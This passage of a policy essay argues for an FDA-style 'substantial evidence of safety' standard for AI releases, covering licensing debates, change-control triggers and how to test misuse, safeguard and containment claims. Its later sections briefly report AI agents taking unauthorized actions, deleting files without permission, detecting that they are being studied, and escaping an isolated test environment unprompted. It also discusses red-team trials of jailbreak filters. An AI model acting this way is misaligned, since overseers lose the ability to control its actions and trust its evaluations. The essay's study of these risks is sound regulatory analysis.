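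Salvador's count of two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010 also makes the record look more reassuring than it is. The count ends before the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, and omits the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, because foreign airlines operated those planes. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modification of a 1960s design. During development, Boeing let an automatic control system move part of the tail about four times as far as its initial safety analysis had assumed, and the FAA did not fully reassess the system. So a respected regulator missed the importance of a change to an approved product, and AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does.

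The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, because regulators judge devices in narrow settings. Although good tests are lacking, it proposes setting up the approval gate anyway, with light requirements. Developers would at first have to disclose more and let outsiders examine their models, perhaps in a sandbox (a small, supervised release under realistic conditions). The regulator would learn from each application, then set fixed endpoints and thresholds. This fits the history of drug regulation fairly well. However, the public might read too much into early approvals, and companies might lobby to keep the requirements light.

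The AI Now Institute doubts that an approval gate can work for the underlying model. It thinks FDA methods translate best to finished applications, where someone can say what the system should do. For the model itself, it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models well enough for others to test the products built on them.

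### The case against licensing

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject the idea of FDA-style licensing for AI. They ask what expertise a single AI agency would have, since judging AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging it in music or transport, and existing agencies already have most of that knowledge. This is a good argument against having one agency for every use of AI, but it is weaker for hazards that aren't specific to one industry, such as an AI agent that ignores the limits on its permissions.

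Thierer and Chilson also argue that companies update their systems weekly or even daily, so many formal audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. Auditing an algorithm differs from auditing accounts because people disagree about how to rank privacy, accuracy and safety. That disagreement would make it hard to certify a system as "trustworthy", but it matters less for a specific claim, such as that a filter blocks instructions for making nerve gas.

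Guha and colleagues worry about who could afford a licence. They cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and expect a demanding AI regime to protect the largest companies. They also expect evasion, especially abroad. Koonin distinguishes regulating uses of AI, which looks feasible, from regulating the development of more capable models, which no country can control alone. The drug law keeps most bad foreign drugs out of American pharmacies, though it has never stopped other countries from making them. A release standard for AI could similarly keep bad commercial services off the market, but it could hardly do the same for models that anyone can download.

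Guha and colleagues' most useful objection concerns the size of the risk. After news reports that chatbots could help students plan a pandemic, they found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If chatbots add no more than that, the government might do better to watch laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. A good standard of evidence would answer this objection by requiring a control group.

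### What events since 2024 have changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. The published details of its training imply that it took less than a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Salvador suggests for deciding which models to regulate. Guha's group had correctly warned that smaller models would escape such a threshold.

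Enforcement against the big American developers now looks easier than it did. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models. But a letter could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Regulators also have access to more information. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rules that Carpenter and Ezell described, but California and the European Union now require large developers to report on their models and on serious incidents. These developers are few and well known, so finding them is no longer much of an obstacle.

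The product is as hard to define as ever, because running the same model with different software can more than triple its score on the same test. Unknown harms also remain a serious problem, since OpenAI learned of some of its agents' unauthorized actions only months after they happened.

Some of the evidence that Guha's group wanted on the size of the biological risk now exists. Hong's laboratory trial found no clear uplift, which supports the sceptics' view of models from mid-2025. The trial also shows that researchers can measure the added risk, though slowly.

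### Whether developers should have to prove a benefit

A drug company must show that its product does some good, but it is not obvious that an AI developer should have to. People can try a chatbot cheaply, see whether a letter it writes is useful, and stop paying if it isn't. Thierer and Chilson say that companies are already motivated to produce useful and safe services. A patient who recovers after taking a pill, by contrast, can't tell whether the pill caused the recovery. A developer also could never prove all the benefits of a system with thousands of uses.

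Users can misjudge AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged its effect on their speed. But a programmer who makes this mistake mostly wastes his own or his employer's time, and the law doesn't usually require proof that a product saves time.

The case for requiring proof is much stronger when the buyer is not the person affected. The AI Now Institute gives hiring, insurance, health care, education and finance as examples. An employer may be happy with software that sorts job applications in seconds, even if it rejects the best candidates. The applicants can't switch to another product, and may not know that the employer used software to sort them.

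The AI Now Institute also argues that because AI will always carry some potential for harm, regulators have to ask whether the benefits outweigh it, which they can't do without evidence of benefit. The FDA reasoned this way when it banned Panalba. But if a developer can show that its system adds almost no risk, even a very small benefit would outweigh it.

A developer should have to prove a benefit when it relies on that benefit to excuse a risk. Suppose a model helps biologists design vaccines, and nobody can remove the information it contains about dangerous viruses without ruining it for that work. If the developer wants permission to supply the model to selected laboratories, it should show in a controlled comparison that laboratories do better work with the model than without it. A long waiting list of laboratories would not be enough to prove the benefit.

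### A safeguard is a treatment

The maker of a safeguard always has to prove a benefit, because a safeguard's only purpose is to reduce harm. The drug law's wording therefore fits safeguards closely. The definition of substantial evidence would need few other changes if "filter" replaced "drug". Like drugs, filters have side effects, since they also block some harmless requests.

A label would be useful here too. Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier applied only to the technique in Amazon's report, so a customer who took it as evidence of protection against jailbreaks in general would be using the classifier off-label.

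### A model definition

For the other kinds of safety claim, a legislature would have to adapt the drug law's wording further. It might write something like this:

> "Substantial evidence of safety" means evidence, including at least one adequate and well-controlled study, from which qualified experts with no stake in the release could fairly conclude that a stated safety claim is true. Before the study begins, the developer must state the claim in writing, including the harm and how investigators will measure it. The study must cover the conditions of use that the developer will allow, and the misuse and modification that it can reasonably foresee. Investigators must use a control that shows what would happen without the system or, for a claim about a safeguard, without the safeguard. They must test the version that the developer will release, or one at least as likely to cause the harm.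 The whole confidence interval for the result must lie on the safe side of a margin that the regulator set beforehand. Independent investigators must reproduce the result with new test material, or confirmatory evidence that is unlikely to share the study's errors must support it. The developer must repeat the affected tests after any change or discovery that could move the result past the margin, and must submit every study of the claim, including unfinished and unfavourable ones.

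A developer would have to make a specific claim that can be tested, such as "Access to our model raises the share of novices who complete these three laboratory tasks by less than 5 percentage points," rather than "Our model is safe," which can't be. The regulator would choose the hazards and could reject a claim that was too easy to meet, since a developer might otherwise make claims only about minor hazards.

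The conditions of use would replace a drug's indication. They would specify who can use the system, which tools it has and whether people can download it. They would also cover foreseeable misuse, because there is no doctor to prevent it. People can remove the safeguards from a model they download, so investigators would have to test a downloadable model without them.

Guha's group is right that investigators should compare a model with what people can already find, but that baseline changes as other models are released. In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable by showing that other models could find the same software flaws. That was a good reason to doubt that withdrawing Fable would protect anyone. But if every developer could use this argument as proof of safety, the total danger from AI could keep rising while each new model passed. For claims about misuse, the regulator should therefore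 fix a control without AI, such as internet search, and use the comparison with rival models only when deciding what to do about a system that fails.

The regulator should normally require automated tests to be replicated, but could accept confirmatory evidence in place of a second laboratory trial with human volunteers.

The version includes the harness and the effort level. The words "at least as likely to cause the harm" allow a developer to test a model with its filters off and apply the result to the filtered product, but not to test last year's weaker model in place of this year's.

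The margin would be the maximum added harm allowed or, for a safeguard, the minimum reduction in harm required. The regulator has to set it, because developers would have reason to choose a generous one. How much added risk of a biological attack is tolerable is a political question.

### When a change requires new tests

Guha and colleagues ask when an update is so substantial that the developer should have to apply again. The FDA has long had to answer this question for changes in drug manufacturing. A company needs approval before it sells a drug made with a major change, must notify the agency of a moderate change, and can list minor changes in an annual report.

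For AI medical devices, the FDA has added the "predetermined change control plan". The company describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. It can then make those updates without a new application. According to Guha and colleagues, the plans don't cover a move to a new setting or group of patients. The same idea could work for general-purpose systems, with triggers like these:

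| Change or discovery | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new kind of access for an agent, such as the open internet | Run full studies of every required claim before release |
| Further training of an approved model, or a change to a filter | Run short tests agreed in advance, and a full study of any claim whose short test fails |
| A change to the screen layout that leaves the model, tools and safeguards alone | Record it in a log that the regulator can inspect |
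| A new jailbreak, a more powerful harness or a serious incident | Run short tests of the affected claims within days |

The last row has no close parallel in manufacturing because a model, unlike a pill, can become stronger when somebody in another country writes better software.

Each short test should compare the updated system with the version that the regulator approved, not with the previous version, so that small losses of safety can't add up unnoticed. Short tests produce false alarms. If a developer updates its system every week, and each test has a 2.5% chance of failing a system that is no worse, the developer has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A failed short test should therefore delay that update and lead to a fuller study, not to the withdrawal of the whole product.

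This partly answers Thierer and Chilson, because most weekly updates would need only a log entry or a short test. A major new model would still need full studies, which could take months.

When a customer modifies the model, the customer should have to run the tests. Many customers couldn't run them without help, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, so the developer would have to supply the tests or forbid modifications it hasn't studied. The developer could enforce such a ban against customers who use the model on the developer's computers, but not against people who have downloaded a copy.

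### The three claims under the definition

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give novices real help with a biological weapon. Hong's trial is the best existing example of the evidence the developer would need, but nobody has repeated it, and it was too small to rule out a modest rise in the success rate. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points would take about 520 people in each group, nearly seven times as many as Hong's team had. By the time the developer had trained and tested all the participants, it would probably want to sell a more capable model, and the result would not apply to that model.

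For weak models, developers can show inability with fewer resources by using a written test. If a model can't answer questions that any competent helper could answer, it is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. But leading models were outscoring experts on such tests by 2025, so their developers usually could not meet the definition for a claim of inability and would have to rely on safeguards.

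A claim about safeguards fits the standard much better, because investigators can compare a model with and without its filter in a few days. The main difficulty is deciding whether to count requests or attacks. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests may still fail against someone who keeps trying, so the developer should make a claim about whole attacks, for example that fewer than 5% of expert teams can get past the filter in two weeks. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need 59 independent teams to try and all fail. If 11 teams tried and all failed, that would be enough to show with the same confidence that fewer than a quarter of such teams can succeed, which may be the most that a developer can prove in practice.

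Even 59 teams can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the evidence for a safeguard would go out of date as attackers developed new ones. Approval should therefore expire after perhaps six months unless the developer repeats the tests. The definition also offers no way to approve a safeguard on a downloadable model if users can remove it.

The hardest claim to prove is that a system won't misbehave of its own accord. The definition of "substantial evidence" is still workable for common failures. A developer could claim that its new coding agent deletes files without permission no more often than its old one, randomly assign willing customers to one or the other, and count the unauthorized deletions in the logs. The old agent is a poor standard if it was dangerous, so the regulator might also want a comparison with human contractors who have the same permissions.

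If the model detects that it is in a study, the study has not covered the real conditions of use, and a larger sample would not fix that. And no study of practical size could rule out a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion sessions.

A developer can sometimes replace the claim that an agent won't try to exceed its permissions with a claim about containment, that a monitor will stop the agent if it tries. This is again a claim about a safeguard, and a study could support it. Testers can order the agent to break out, with the monitor on and off, and count how often it succeeds. But an agent acting on a tester's orders may not try as hard, or as cleverly, as one pursuing its own aim. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to.
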